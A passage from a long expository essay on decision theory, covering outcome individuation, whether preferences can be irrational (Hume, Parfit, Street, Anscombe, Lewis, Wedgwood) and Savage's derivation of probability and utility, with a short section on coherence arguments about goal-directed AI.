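Broome still has to say which distinctions between outcomes are legitimate. He answers that a difference justifies a preference if it affects how good the outcomes are. If staying at home after refusing to climb really would be cowardly, that makes it worse, so Maurice may treat it as a separate outcome. In a harder case from Filipović, Maurice would spend the day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether this makes staying at home worse, we seem to need to know already whether it is reasonable for him to mind.

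### Whose indifference?

Mamou thinks Broome asks decision theory to tell us which list of outcomes is right, when we need a separate theory of how to represent decisions for that. A description of a decision is supposed to include everything relevant that the agent cares about. In a textbook bet on the colour of a ball, for example, the outcomes include only money because the agent is assumed to care about nothing else. If she also liked looking at red balls, the outcomes would include that too. Maurice can claim that the list of three outcomes includes everything relevant he cares about, or that the list of four does, but not both. He is irrational if it is the list of three, but not if it is the list of four.

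The essay about Alice reaches a similar position by defining an outcome as everything that matters to her for its own sake, and nothing else. She doesn't care how the atoms in the sun are arranged, so possibilities that differ only in that arrangement count as the same outcome. On this view, Broome is right that the axioms have force only if agents are indifferent between some possibilities, but that indifference can come from the agent's own preferences rather than from a requirement of rationality.

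An experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), which Mamou discusses, shows how this could count against someone. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. People usually prefer a programme that will save 200 of them to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. But given a choice between a programme under which 400 people will die and one with a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will, they usually choose the gamble. The two choices are the same if only the number of survivors matters. Someone who made both choices could say that being saved is different from not dying. But if she admits that she cares only about how many people survive, she is inconsistent by her own values.

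Filipović objects that this excuses too many people, because anyone with cyclic preferences can find something about the alternatives that matters to them. His example is Herb, who wants only a high return on his investments. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have bought Volkswagen. If this feeling matters to him, he can treat "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as a separate outcome.

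Yet if Herb cares only about his return, he has no reason to draw this distinction, since turning down Volkswagen doesn't change what Fiat pays. If his hatred of the comparison matters to him in its own right, then he cares about more than his return, and his choices are odd but no longer inconsistent. The objection does show that we can't tell from his three choices alone whether he cares only about his return.

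Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares that staying at home would mean refusing to climb a mountain. If he doesn't, or had never noticed that his preferences went in a circle, he is irrational. Dreier would also check that Maurice prefers staying at home, having turned down only Rome, to mountaineering. Mamou replies that this is the wrong comparison for some people who make Maurice's choices. Mauricette loves skiing and loves cities even more, but she gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. Her explanation distinguishes going to Rome when she could have stayed at home from going when she couldn't, so a test that distinguishes between ways of staying at home doesn't address it.

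Broome's argument is therefore strongest against people who, like Savage, want choices to determine what someone prefers. They cannot appeal to a fact beyond Dora's choices about whether she cares what she has refused. Anyone who takes preferences to be judgements that explain choices can say that some redescriptions are true and others are excuses, though it may be hard to tell them apart.

Filipović prefers to describe outcomes coarsely, so that the agent could have each one whatever else was on offer. A stolen $100 can still be a different outcome from a gift of $100, but staying at home is the same outcome whatever Maurice turned down. Money pumps also work at this level of description, because a dealer trades in vouchers and can take Dora's money however she describes them. The drawback is that Maurice's preferences really are cyclic. Filipović accepts this and concludes that rationality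 requires transitivity only in some kinds of decision.

### Wanting not to maximize expected utility

Some desires cause a different kind of trouble, even if we let agents care about anything. In *A desire that thwarts decision theory*, Schwarz describes someone who wants not to maximize expected utility. She also has a weaker desire for apples and must choose between an apple and a banana.

Suppose that getting the apple adds 1 to the value of an option and that maximizing expected utility subtracts 2. There are three possibilities:

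| Which option maximizes? | Value of the apple | Value of the banana | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the apple | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 | banana |
| Only the banana | 1 | −2 | apple |
| Both | 1 − 2 = −1 | −2 | apple |

Each row leads to a contradiction. For example, if only the apple maximizes expected utility, then the banana is better, so the apple doesn't maximize it. Schwarz concludes that at least one of the options has no well-defined expected utility.

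The agent's ranking of outcomes is as orderly as Dora's. The agent likes best an apple chosen without maximizing, then a banana chosen without maximizing, then an apple chosen by maximizing, and last a banana chosen by maximizing. The problem is that to work out whether the agent will have maximized expected utility, we already need the expected utilities we are trying to calculate. Dora's case avoids this, because we can work out from what she is offered and what she takes whether she will have refused death.

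### Twitching robots

Some AI safety researchers infer from the claim that capable systems will maximize expected utility that these systems will pursue goals, perhaps dangerously. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects that any behaviour maximizes some utility function if we can assign utilities to entire histories of the world. For example, suppose a robot only twitches, and we assign a utility of 1 to every history in which it twitches exactly as it is built to and 0 to every other history. The robot then maximizes expected utility, although it isn't trying to achieve anything.

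How widely Shah's point applies depends on what we know about an agent. A single observed history never shows that an agent is inconsistent because, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes, a utility function could rate that history above all others. For example, someone who saw Dora choose only once, taking ice cream over death, would think her normal.

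If we also know what an agent would have done in situations that never arose, we may find a cycle. Dora's three choices form one if the only outcomes are ice cream, death and nothing. But if outcomes can be whole histories, even a complete list of what an agent would do in every situation is consistent with expected-utility theory, because we can give a utility of 1 to every history in which it acts as listed and 0 to all others. A full ranking of acts like Savage's could still violate the axioms, but only through comparisons that the agent could never face as choices.

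Describing outcomes more finely also makes a utility function less informative. According to *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026), von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is appealing because one number per outcome encodes preferences over uncountably many lotteries. Three outcomes need only three numbers, but if every possible history is a separate outcome, we need a number for each history, and we learn almost nothing about the rest by watching the robot go through one of them.

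With three outcomes, that simplifies things a lot. If every possible history is a separate outcome, there are as many numbers as histories, and we learn almost nothing about the rest by watching the robot live through one.

Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that the robot maximizes a utility function, but argues that a system is goal-directed only if treating it as a maximizer is the best way to predict it. The shortest program that predicts the robot might just print "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the whole world and searched for the action with the highest utility would be longer and no more accurate. By contrast, it is usually easier to predict a chess program by asking what move would help it win than by working through its code.

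Shah replied that if this is meant as an argument about danger, it would also apply to laptops, since many people without technical knowledge find it easiest to think of their laptops as having goals. He also thought Fernandez's view was compatible with his own, because Shah had wanted people to base arguments about AI risk on goal-directedness rather than utility maximization.

Grace (2021) gives a different reply in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Even if coherence rules out no behaviour, some behaviour may become more likely as agents become more coherent. And an agent whose behaviour fits some utility function may still have conflicting preferences. Grace imagines an assistant program that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now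 pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. An observer could suppose that it wanted this series of deals. But if it actually wants its user to have both a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change, and so do the people who built it.

Grace expects that such changes will usually make a system more goal-directed, because a system that stops working against itself wastes less effort. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and points out that humans have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years. Her reply also depends on the program having preferences that its behaviour doesn't determine. Someone who defines preferences by choices would have to find the conflict in the program's other choices, such as whether it would take the $5 membership if offered all three deals at once.

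## Deciding whether some preferences are irrational in themselves

Bob prefers death to ice cream, and his preferences are consistent even when the outcomes are described in the plainest way, so he doesn't need Dora's finer descriptions. Anyone who still thinks he is irrational must object to the preference itself. Broome's requirements of indifference are one such objection, since they forbid certain preferences whatever else the agent wants. Philosophers disagree about whether any such requirements exist and, if so, whether they belong to decision theory.

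### Can a preference be contrary to reason?

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argues that no preference is contrary to reason. He is attacking the view that reason and passion compete to control us and that reason ought to win. Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise* traces that view back at least to Plato. Hume says it would not be contrary to reason for him to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, or to choose his own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness.

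Hume argues that reason deals in truth and falsehood. A belief can conflict with reason because it may represent the world wrongly, but a passion doesn't represent anything. A man no more describes the world by being angry than by being thirsty or more than five feet tall. People do call some passions unreasonable, and Hume allows this in two cases. The passion may depend on something that doesn't exist, as with the woman who wrongly thinks that her ice cream is poisoned. Or the person may choose means that won't achieve her end, as with someone who crosses the road for ice cream to a van that sells only newspapers. Hume says that the mistake in both cases lies in a belief, and Bob makes neither mistake.

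Hume can also explain why Bob still seems irrational. He thought some passions are so calm that we mistake them for reason, and he counted the love of life among them. We hardly notice that we have it, so someone who lacks it seems to have made an error. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that Bob makes no error, because people would feel just as calm if they could simply see that death is worse than ice cream.

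The argument also implies more than most decision theorists would accept. If preferences cannot be criticized because they are neither true nor false, then Cleo's cycle of preferences cannot be criticized either. Someone who thinks that Cleo is irrational and Bob is not needs a different reason for not criticizing Bob.

### A theory of means

The usual reason is that decision theory deals only with means. Thoma (2017) says in *Advice for the Steady* that most decision theorists assume their subject is instrumental rationality, which requires people to take the best means to whatever they want. She points out that they can assume this and still think there is more to practical reason. There may be truths about which ends people ought to have, and these would belong to another subject. If so, a good argument that Bob's preference is irrational would fall outside decision theory and wouldn't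 refute it.

Thoma's own view suggests a way to criticize Bob without judging his ends. She thinks an agent's choices should be judged by her more basic desires for the simpler things that outcomes contain, whereas decision theorists usually judge them by her preferences between outcomes. Suppose Bob wants to finish a novel and see his sister again, enjoys sweet things, and wants nothing that only death could give him. Ranking death at the top serves these desires badly, even if his ranking satisfies every axiom.

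The same standard makes it harder to criticize Cleo. Thoma argues that if we judge people by their basic desires, the core requirements of orthodox decision theory apply only to those who also want their choice dispositions to stay stable over time and across situations. Her standard also doesn't count against Bob in the case that matters here, where his basic desires match his ranking.

### Pain on future Tuesdays

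In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues against Hume's followers that a desire can be irrational without involving any false belief. He imagines a man who cares equally about every part of his future, except that he doesn't care at all about pains or pleasures on future Tuesdays. This man would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one it hurts, and that Tuesdays are just part of a conventional calendar.

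His preferences do not violate the axioms. Suppose each unit of pain lowers his utility by 1, unless it falls on a future Tuesday, when it lowers it by 0. He then chooses ten units of pain on Tuesday, which leave his utility unchanged, over one unit on Wednesday, which lowers it by 1. On any given day his preferences can be as consistent as Bob's.

The man's preferences do change from day to day, because Parfit stipulates that on Tuesdays he cares in the normal way about what is happening to him. A dealer might charge him a dollar on Monday to move the operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and another on Tuesday morning to move it back. But anyone who changes her mind can lose money like this, and if the man expects the second offer, he can refuse the first.

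Parfit objects that the man prefers the worse of two pains for no reason, since the fact that a pain will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. He compares this attitude with more common ones. Many people care less about pains further in the future. Someone who cared equally about all pains in the next twelve months, and half as much about later ones, would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks of pain in eleven months. Parfit finds this attitude harder to defend than a gradual decline in concern, because it draws an arbitrary line. He makes the same criticism of a man who gives generously to flood victims less than a mile from his home but won't help those a mile and a quarter away.

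Parfit still permits many odd desires. In his view, it isn't irrational to love cold showers, hate the sound of squeaking chalk, or enjoy a food that disgusts everyone else. He even defends some desires for death. He discusses a claim that certain Japanese couples have leapt from precipices at the height of ecstasy because they wanted their lives to end at the best point. Since ecstasy declines, he thinks death may be worth desiring for such a couple. He calls a desire irrational when its object is in no respect worth wanting, or is worth avoiding. The clearest cases involve treating equally bad pains differently because of when or where they occur.

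Parfit adds in *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995) that if there can't be reasons for caring about things, we ought to conclude that there can't be reasons for believing things either. Hume could answer that beliefs can misrepresent the world and desires can't. Humeans who criticize Cleo can't rely on that answer, because they already judge preferences by a standard other than truth. They can say instead that their standard comes from Cleo's own ends, while Parfit's comes from outside the agent.

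### A defence of the Tuesday agent

The philosopher Sharon Street, who thinks our reasons ultimately depend on what we value, replied to Parfit in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She imagines the Tuesday agent in detail and asks whether he still seems irrational. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes two versions of him that she distinguishes.

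In the first version, his preferences change at midnight. His earlier self arranges for him to suffer on Tuesday, and his Tuesday self tries to undo the plan. It is almost as if someone else took over his body each Tuesday, so part of our complaint may be the moral one that the earlier self is treating the later one badly.

The second version, Indy, is always indifferent to Tuesday pain, including on Tuesdays. He feels the pain but remains calm, as a Buddhist monk might when touching hot coals, so he doesn't really suffer. It therefore seems sensible for him to schedule painful operations for Tuesdays.

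The post objects that Indy is the wrong example. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice one day that pain no longer bothered him and infer that it was Tuesday. His preferences may therefore depend on how pain affects him, not on the date itself. The post proposes a third version, whose psychology is the same every day and who discounts pain on Tuesdays simply because it is Tuesday.

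To tell the two apart, we could offer Indy a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. On Tuesday, a machine would make him think it was Wednesday, so that he couldn't detach himself from the pain. If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, as someone who really doesn't care about future Tuesdays would, we can no longer call his choice reasonable on the grounds that he will be calm.

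This is a good objection to using Indy as a reply to Parfit, whose own agent cares about pain in the normal way when Tuesday arrives. But it doesn't show that the third version is irrational. The post relies on intuition for that, and a Humean would expect us to be baffled by someone so unlike ourselves. Parfit could answer that we can say exactly what the man gets wrong: he treats the date as if it made pain matter less. But the man doesn't believe that it does, so the dispute is about whether caring less about something can be a mistake without resting on a false belief.

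### A saucer of mud

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud, though not for any purpose. We would probably ask what is desirable about it. Perhaps it symbolizes something, or he finds it delightful, or he just wants something to call his own. If he rejects every suggestion, we no longer understand what he means by saying that he wants it.

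Bond explains in *On Desiring the Desirable* that Anscombe thinks someone who wants a thing must see it "under the aspect of some good". He can be wrong about whether the thing has the feature he wants it for, but that feature must really be a form of good. We can understand someone who wants a saucer of mud because he thinks the mud will cure his rash, even if it won't. But if he wants it because the saucer is eleven centimetres across, we still need to know what is good about that.

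Parfit thinks people can have pointless desires and are irrational if they do. Anscombe's demand has to be met before we can ask whether the man's desire is irrational, because until he answers we have no clear grounds for saying that he wants the mud at all.

How much Anscombe's demand rules out depends on what counts as an answer. Parfit borrows an example from Thomas Nagel, in which someone wants there to be parsley on the moon and tries to smuggle some onto a rocket, simply because he likes the idea. If liking the idea is enough, almost anyone can meet the demand. If it isn't, Anscombe would have to deny that the smuggler wants parsley on the moon, despite the trouble he is taking to get it there. She could reply that the idea is funny, and that being funny is a form of good. Parfit seems to see some such merit in the idea, since he calls it an excellent whim and says wanting parsley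 in the sea would be a poor one.

### Charity towards the agent

An observer who can't question an agent has the further problem that different combinations of beliefs and utilities can explain the same action. Suppose Ann crosses the road to the ice-cream van, and the chance of an accident is one in a million. The natural explanation is that she wants ice cream and expects to get it. But we could also attribute to her Bob's utilities and the belief that crossing will almost certainly kill her, with only a one-in-a-million chance of getting her ice cream.

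| | Natural explanation | Perverse explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that crossing brings ice cream | 0.999999 | 0.000001 |
| Probability that crossing brings death | 0.000001 | 0.999999 |
| Utility of ice cream | 1 | 0 |
| Utility of death | 0 | 1 |
| Expected utility of crossing | 0.999999 | 0.999999 |
| Expected utility of staying at home | 0.99999 | 0.99999 |

Both explanations predict that she will cross. If we swap death and ice cream only in an agent's desires, as we did to create Bob, her choices change, but they stay the same if we also swap the two in her beliefs about where her acts lead.

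The philosopher David Lewis concluded that interpreters need a principle of charity. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974) and *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he says we should look for beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the agent's life. Ann has seen ice-cream vans before, so she should expect ice cream from this one. Charity also involves favouring simple desires over arbitrarily complicated ones. In the later paper, Lewis contrasts a basic desire for long life with a desire to live long unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. Both desires could fit someone's behaviour equally well, but we should ascribe the first.

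Lewis treats charity as a presumption that evidence can defeat. Suppose Bob refuses ice cream whenever anyone offers it, explains his preference fluently, and seems to know what ice cream and death are. To maintain that he really prefers ice cream, we would have to attribute to him bizarre beliefs about what his words mean and what his actions will achieve, so it is more charitable to attribute one bizarre desire.

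We can't yet conclude from this limit on interpreters what Bob ought to prefer. If nobody could ever correctly ascribe his preference to anyone, nobody would have it and there would be nobody to criticize. If an interpreter can ascribe it once she has enough evidence, she still can't use charity to decide whether Bob ought to have it. Similarly, jurors use the presumption of innocence to decide when to convict, but nobody can use it to decide which acts should be crimes.

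Charity also depends on a standard that it doesn't supply. If interpreters should ascribe reasonable desires, they must already know which desires are reasonable, and Hume's followers and Parfit disagree about that. If interpreters should ascribe only normal desires, their only objection to Bob is that he is unusual.

The same rule can govern both how we interpret people's preferences and what they ought to prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes Donald Davidson's argument that we must try to interpret "preferred to" as transitive, just as we do with "longer than". But people who think Cleo ought to have transitive preferences usually give her a separate reason, such as the money she could lose. To criticize Bob on the basis of charity, we would need a comparable reason for him to change his preferences, and the risk of losing money isn't one, because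 no dealer can exploit him.

### Replacing preference with goodness

Parfit and Anscombe both connect wanting with what is good or worth wanting. A decision theorist might try to build this connection into the theory by requiring people to desire each thing exactly as much as they believe it to be good. Bob would then be irrational if he believed ice cream was better than death.

*Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) discusses Lewis's 1988 refutation of this proposal. In its simplest form, the proposal says that the desirability of a proposition A equals the probability that A is good. In Jeffrey's theory, learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. If the proposal is right, learning A can't change the probability that A is good either, so A and "A is good" must be probabilistically independent.

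Further evidence can destroy that independence. For example, two tosses of a fair coin are independent. But if we learn that at least one of them landed heads, the probability that the second did rises to 2/3, and it falls back to 1/2 if we then learn that the first landed heads. In the same way, someone who satisfied the proposal could violate it after learning something new, even if she revised her beliefs correctly. Hájek and Pettit look for views opposed to Hume's that escape the result, including one on which what counts as good depends partly on the agent's state of mind.

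Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, would remove preferences from the theory of rational choice. He argues against neo-Humeans, who say that rational choices maximize expected utility and that utility measures subjective preference. He claims that no utility function can measure preferences as neo-Humeans understand them. He considers three things a preference might be.

A preference might be a liking, but a reasonable person's likings don't always give a single ranking. For example, she can enjoy a friend's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous, so she likes seeing him more than staying at home in one way and less in another.

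A preference might instead be a kind of choice. Suppose someone thinks neither an army career nor a church career is better than the other, and counts both as eligible. She then hears of an army career that pays $500 more. It is better than the first army career but not better than the church, so the first army career is no longer eligible and the church still is. If preferring one option to another means counting it as eligible and the other as not, she now prefers the church to the first army career, although she didn't before. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each career the same number whatever else is available. Splitting each career into different outcomes according to what else is available, as Dora split ice cream, would not help, because, as Wedgwood points out, the representation theorem needs the same outcomes to appear in every lottery.

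The third possibility is that preferring A to B means believing that A is better. But suppose she is 51% confident that A is better by one unit and 49% confident that B is better by a hundred. She should choose B, although she thinks A is probably better. We could instead say that she prefers the option with the higher expected goodness, which is B by 49 − 0.51 = 48.49 units. But then, Wedgwood says, the expectation of goodness guides her choice, and we don't need preferences or utilities. He concludes that rational choices maximize the expectation of a kind of goodness he calls choiceworthiness.

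The argument about choices is the least convincing of the three. Wedgwood himself describes a way to represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions, on which an option is eligible if at least one function ranks it highest. In the career example, some functions would rank the church above both army careers and others would rank it below both, but all would rank the better-paid army career above the first. The first army career then becomes ineligible when the better-paid one is added, though no function changes. A neo-Humean who adopts this method has to give up the claim that every rational agent has a single utility function, and has to deny that eligibility alone reveals preference. She can still hold that rationality serves whatever people want.

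She might also say that a preference is an overall evaluation that needn't match any belief about what is better. Wedgwood considers a similar proposal by Daniel Hausman and treats it as equivalent to the value-judgement view, because Hausman doesn't explain how his evaluations differ from value judgements. Bob's case suggests a difference, since he might rank death above ice cream while believing that death is no better, and a Humean can accept that description as literally true.

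### What the views imply about Bob

| View | Is Bob irrational? |
|---|---|
| Hume | No. His preference involves no false belief and no mistake about means. |
| Decision theory as a theory of means | No. Whether he should have other ends is a question for another subject. |
| Parfit | Yes, unless something about death is worth wanting or something about ice cream is bad enough to justify avoiding it at that price. |
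| Street | Not if his values are coherent, however strange they are. |
| Anscombe | We don't understand his preference until he tells us what is good about death or bad about ice cream. |
| Lewis on charity | We should look for another interpretation first. If none is better, he has the preference, and whether he should have it remains open. |
| Wedgwood | Yes, if he chooses death while expecting ice cream to be more choiceworthy. |

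Bob only slightly prefers death to going on living with nothing, so he is unusual mainly in his dread of ice cream. Parfit and Anscombe should therefore ask him what is so terrible about it. If the taste is agony to him, Anscombe can understand him, and Parfit wouldn't call the distaste irrational. If he would enjoy the taste and dreads it anyway, Parfit would say he has no reason to choose death. But unlike the Tuesday man, Bob doesn't draw an arbitrary line between equally bad pains, so Parfit would have to rely on his more general claim about what is worth wanting, which Hume's followers have less reason to accept.

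Wedgwood's verdict depends on what Bob believes about goodness. If Bob sincerely believes that death is the more choiceworthy outcome, choosing it fits his beliefs, and a critic would need substantive limits on belief to show that he shouldn't believe this. Parfit, Anscombe and Wedgwood all need to know why Bob ranks death above ice cream, but his act preferences reveal only the ranking.

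## Recovering probability and utility from choices between acts

An observer who has only Ann's ranking of acts must infer both her beliefs and her desires from it. Savage's theorem comes with a procedure for this. The observer uses bets to find out which events Ann thinks more likely, turns that order into probabilities, and then uses the probabilities to measure her utilities.

### From bets to probabilities

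As with Savage's two eggs, the observer offers Ann bets with the same prizes. If she would rather bet on rain than on her train being late to win an ice cream, she thinks rain is more likely.

The observer needs Ann's whole ranking, but a choice among three options reveals only her favourite. Savage's example is a man who is hot and likes a swim best, then a shower, then a glass of beer. Once he has chosen the swim, we can't ask him to choose between the shower and the beer, because he would be choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer. W. Allen Wallis suggested having the man rank all three, then drawing two at random and giving him whichever he ranked higher. If he misreports his ranking, he may get the one he likes less.

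From his axioms, Savage proved that the resulting order of events has three properties that any order of probabilities must have:

1. The order is complete and transitive.
2. No event is less likely than an impossible one, and a certain event is more likely than an impossible one.
3. If D can't happen together with B or with C, then B is at least as likely as C exactly when "B or D" is at least as likely as "C or D".

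The third property means that Ann's preference between two bets shouldn't change if both also pay out in a case where neither did before. If she would rather bet on rain than on snow, she should still prefer rain when both bets also pay out on a dry day.

These properties are not enough to determine numerical probabilities. If there are only two states and Ann thinks rain more likely than dry weather, any probability of rain above one half fits. With more states, there may be no probabilities that fit. Savage's revised edition credits Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg with finding, in 1959, orders over finitely many states that have all three properties but match no probability function.

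Savage's version of continuity solves both problems by requiring that Ann can divide the states as finely as she likes. Ten tosses of a coin, for example, have 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails. Suppose Ann thinks them all equally likely, and we let her bet either on rain or on some number of these sequences. If she prefers betting on rain to betting on 307 sequences, but prefers betting on 308 sequences to betting on rain, her probability for rain lies between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or roughly between 0.2998 and 0.3008. With twenty tosses, we could narrow it down to an interval less than one millionth wide. Her probability for rain is the only number that lies in all such intervals.

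Savage did not need to assume a fair coin. He divided the states into n events such that any r + 1 are together at least as likely as any r. He took the largest number of these events that are together no more likely than rain, divided it by n, and proved that the result approaches a single limit as n grows. Other writers, including Bruno de Finetti, had assumed that the agent can divide the states into any number of equally likely events. Savage found his own axiom easier to accept, although it implies this assumption and somewhat more. He thought that if someone would rather bet on one event than another, she could choose a coin and toss it enough times that adding any single sequence of heads and tails to the less likely event would not change her preference.

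### From probabilities to utilities

Once the observer has Ann's probabilities, he can construct lotteries from ordinary events and measure her utilities by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, using odds that come from her own opinions. It doesn't matter which events he uses, because Savage proved that an agent who satisfies his axioms is indifferent between any two acts that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities. For such an agent, a one-in-100,000 chance of death is equally bad whether it depends on a coin or on the traffic. The observer can therefore treat acts as lotteries and use the earlier theorem to obtain Ann's utility function.

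The uniqueness result has two parts. Suppose Ann's preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

- There is exactly one probability function p that represents her preferences when we combine it with a utility function u that gives each outcome the same number in every state.
- Another such utility function v also represents her preferences, together with p, exactly when v(x) = a × u(x) + b for every outcome x, where a and b are fixed numbers and a is above zero.

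Mathematicians call the change from u to v a positive affine transformation. It amounts to choosing a new zero and unit.

Savage's axioms do not cover everyone who maximizes expected utility. As Baccelli notes in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015), they require infinitely many states and a utility function with an upper and a lower limit. Savage's theorem therefore does not apply to someone who thinks each extra year of life adds as much utility as the last, however many years she has already had.

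Most of modern probability theory assumes that if no two events in an infinite series can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Savage declined to make this an axiom because he knew of no argument that violating it is unreasonable. Wakker (1993), in *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954*, shows that the probabilities in Savage's model cannot have this property.

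### Letting utility vary with the state

The first part of the uniqueness result assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state. To see how much depends on this, let u(s, x) be the utility of outcome x in state s, so that it may vary with the state. For simplicity, suppose there are finitely many states. Choose any positive number k(s) for each state, and let K be the sum of p(s) × k(s) over all the states. Now define new probabilities and utilities:

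q(s) = p(s) × k(s) / K

v(s, x) = u(s, x) / k(s)

Dividing by K makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If we multiply the new probability of a state by the new utility of an outcome there, k(s) cancels:

q(s) × v(s, x) = p(s) × u(s, x) / K

An act's expected utility is the sum of these products over all states, so every act's new expected utility is its old one divided by K. Since K is positive and the same for every act, the ranking of acts does not change.

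We can choose the numbers k(s) freely, so the ranking alone hardly restricts the probabilities. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that if an agent gives every state some positive probability, we can represent her preferences with any other probabilities that are positive in every state. For example, if we set k(s) = 1/p(s), all the states become equally likely. We could do this for every such agent and conclude that they all have the same beliefs and choose differently only because they want different things.

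Suppose Eva thinks she has a 50% chance of dying this year. If she lives, each dollar she wins has a utility of 1 for her. If she dies, the money goes to her heirs and each dollar has a utility of only 0.1. Death is part of the state here, because the observer is offering her bets on her survival and she can't choose whether she survives.

Eva is indifferent between winning $1 if she lives and winning $10 if she dies, since both have an expected utility of 0.5. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her either way would conclude that she thinks survival is ten times as likely as death. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so he would infer that she gives death a probability of 1/11.

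| | Eva's attitudes | The observer's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that she dies | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| Probability that she lives | 1/2 | 10/11 |
| Utility of $10 if she dies | 1 | 10 |
| Utility of $10 if she lives | 10 | 10 |
| Expected utility of a bet paying $10 if she dies | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| Expected utility of a bet paying $10 if she lives | 5 | 9.09 |

In terms of the formula, the observer has used k = 1 for the state in which Eva lives and k = 1/10 for the state in which she dies, so K is 11/20. All his expected utilities are Eva's divided by 11/20, so he will predict every choice she makes between such bets, though he will be wrong about her reasons. For example, he will predict that she would pay at most $1 for a life insurance policy that pays $11, which is a very low price for someone who thinks she has an even chance of dying.

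We also can't tell from her bets how much Eva minds dying. Suppose she dreads death so much that we should subtract 1,000 from the utility of everything that happens if she dies. This lowers the expected utility of every bet by 500 and leaves their order unchanged. From bets on an event, we can learn how much the prizes differ in utility if it happens, but not whether the agent wants it to happen.

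### Could the axioms rule this out?

Two of Savage's axioms seem meant to prevent such mistakes. One requires Eva to rank outcomes the same way in every non-null event, and the other requires her to choose the same event to bet on whatever the prize. She satisfies both, because she prefers more money to less whether she lives or dies, and doubling the prizes on two events doubles the value of both bets.

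The axioms do exclude some agents whose utilities vary with the state. Baccelli discusses a case that the economist Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr. Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and we want to learn from his bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. In one version, he thinks the two results are equally likely, but he would be more cautious about risking money if she died. $x is worth x to him if she lives and the square root of x if she dies.

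Suppose Mr. Smith can bet either on her death or on an event that has a probability of one in ten and can happen only if she lives. With a prize of $100, the bet on her death is worth 5 to him and the other bet is worth 10. With a prize of $9, they are worth 1.5 and 0.9. The size of the prize changes which event he seems to think more likely. This violates the axiom about prizes, so the observer can tell that his bets don't simply reflect his beliefs.

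In another version, Mr. Smith would give up worldly things if his wife died and would then rather have less money than more. A bet of $1 on her death has negative value for him, while a bet on an impossible event has zero value, so judging by his bets, he thinks her death is less likely than an impossible event. This time he violates the axiom that a person ranks outcomes the same way in every event.

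Eva gives no such warning, because her utilities if she dies are a scaled-down copy of her utilities if she lives. Savage's axioms exclude utilities that change order or relative spacing from one state to another, but they allow a change of scale. Stricter axioms about acts wouldn't help, because if one representation fits a ranking of acts, so does every rescaled version, and an axiom about the ranking can't favour one of them over the others.

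Savage defends state-independence by arguing that it holds if the outcomes are described well enough. He imagines someone who has to buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic. The buyer prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket on learning that the picnic won't be near water. Savage says the outcomes are really things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while one's friends swim, rather than owning a bathing suit. The buyer's ranking of those outcomes doesn't depend on where the picnic is.

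By the same method, we could distinguish "$10 to spend" from "$10 for my heirs". But Savage's theory would then require Eva to rank an act that gives her $10 to spend even if she is dead, much as it required Dora to rank ice cream after refusing a death that nobody had offered her. An observer can't offer Eva such an act, so he has no prize that he could pay in both states and know she values equally in both.

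Even with a better description, Savage's theorem would show only that some utility function that doesn't depend on the state fits Eva's preferences, not that the function measures how much she wants things. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, therefore calls state-independence a convention. Even if Eva has definite degrees of belief, he says, we can't tell from her choices between acts whether they are the probabilities that the theorem assigns to her.

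### Dollars and yen

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that the same ranking of acts can have two representations with state-independent utilities, each for a different choice of which acts to call constant. So we can't single out one representation as the natural one just because its utilities are state-independent.

In their example, the states are three possible exchange rates, at which a dollar is worth 100, 125 or 150 yen. The agent is indifferent among three bets, each of which pays a dollar in a different state. If her utility is proportional to the number of dollars she gets, she thinks all three states equally likely.

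In yen, the same bets pay 100 if the first rate holds, 125 if the second does and 150 if the third does, and she is indifferent between them. If her utility is proportional to the number of yen, she must think the states with larger payoffs less likely, and her probabilities are 15/37, 12/37 and 10/37.

| Exchange rate | Probability if utility depends on dollars | Value in yen of winning $1 | Probability if utility depends on yen |
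|---|---|---|---|
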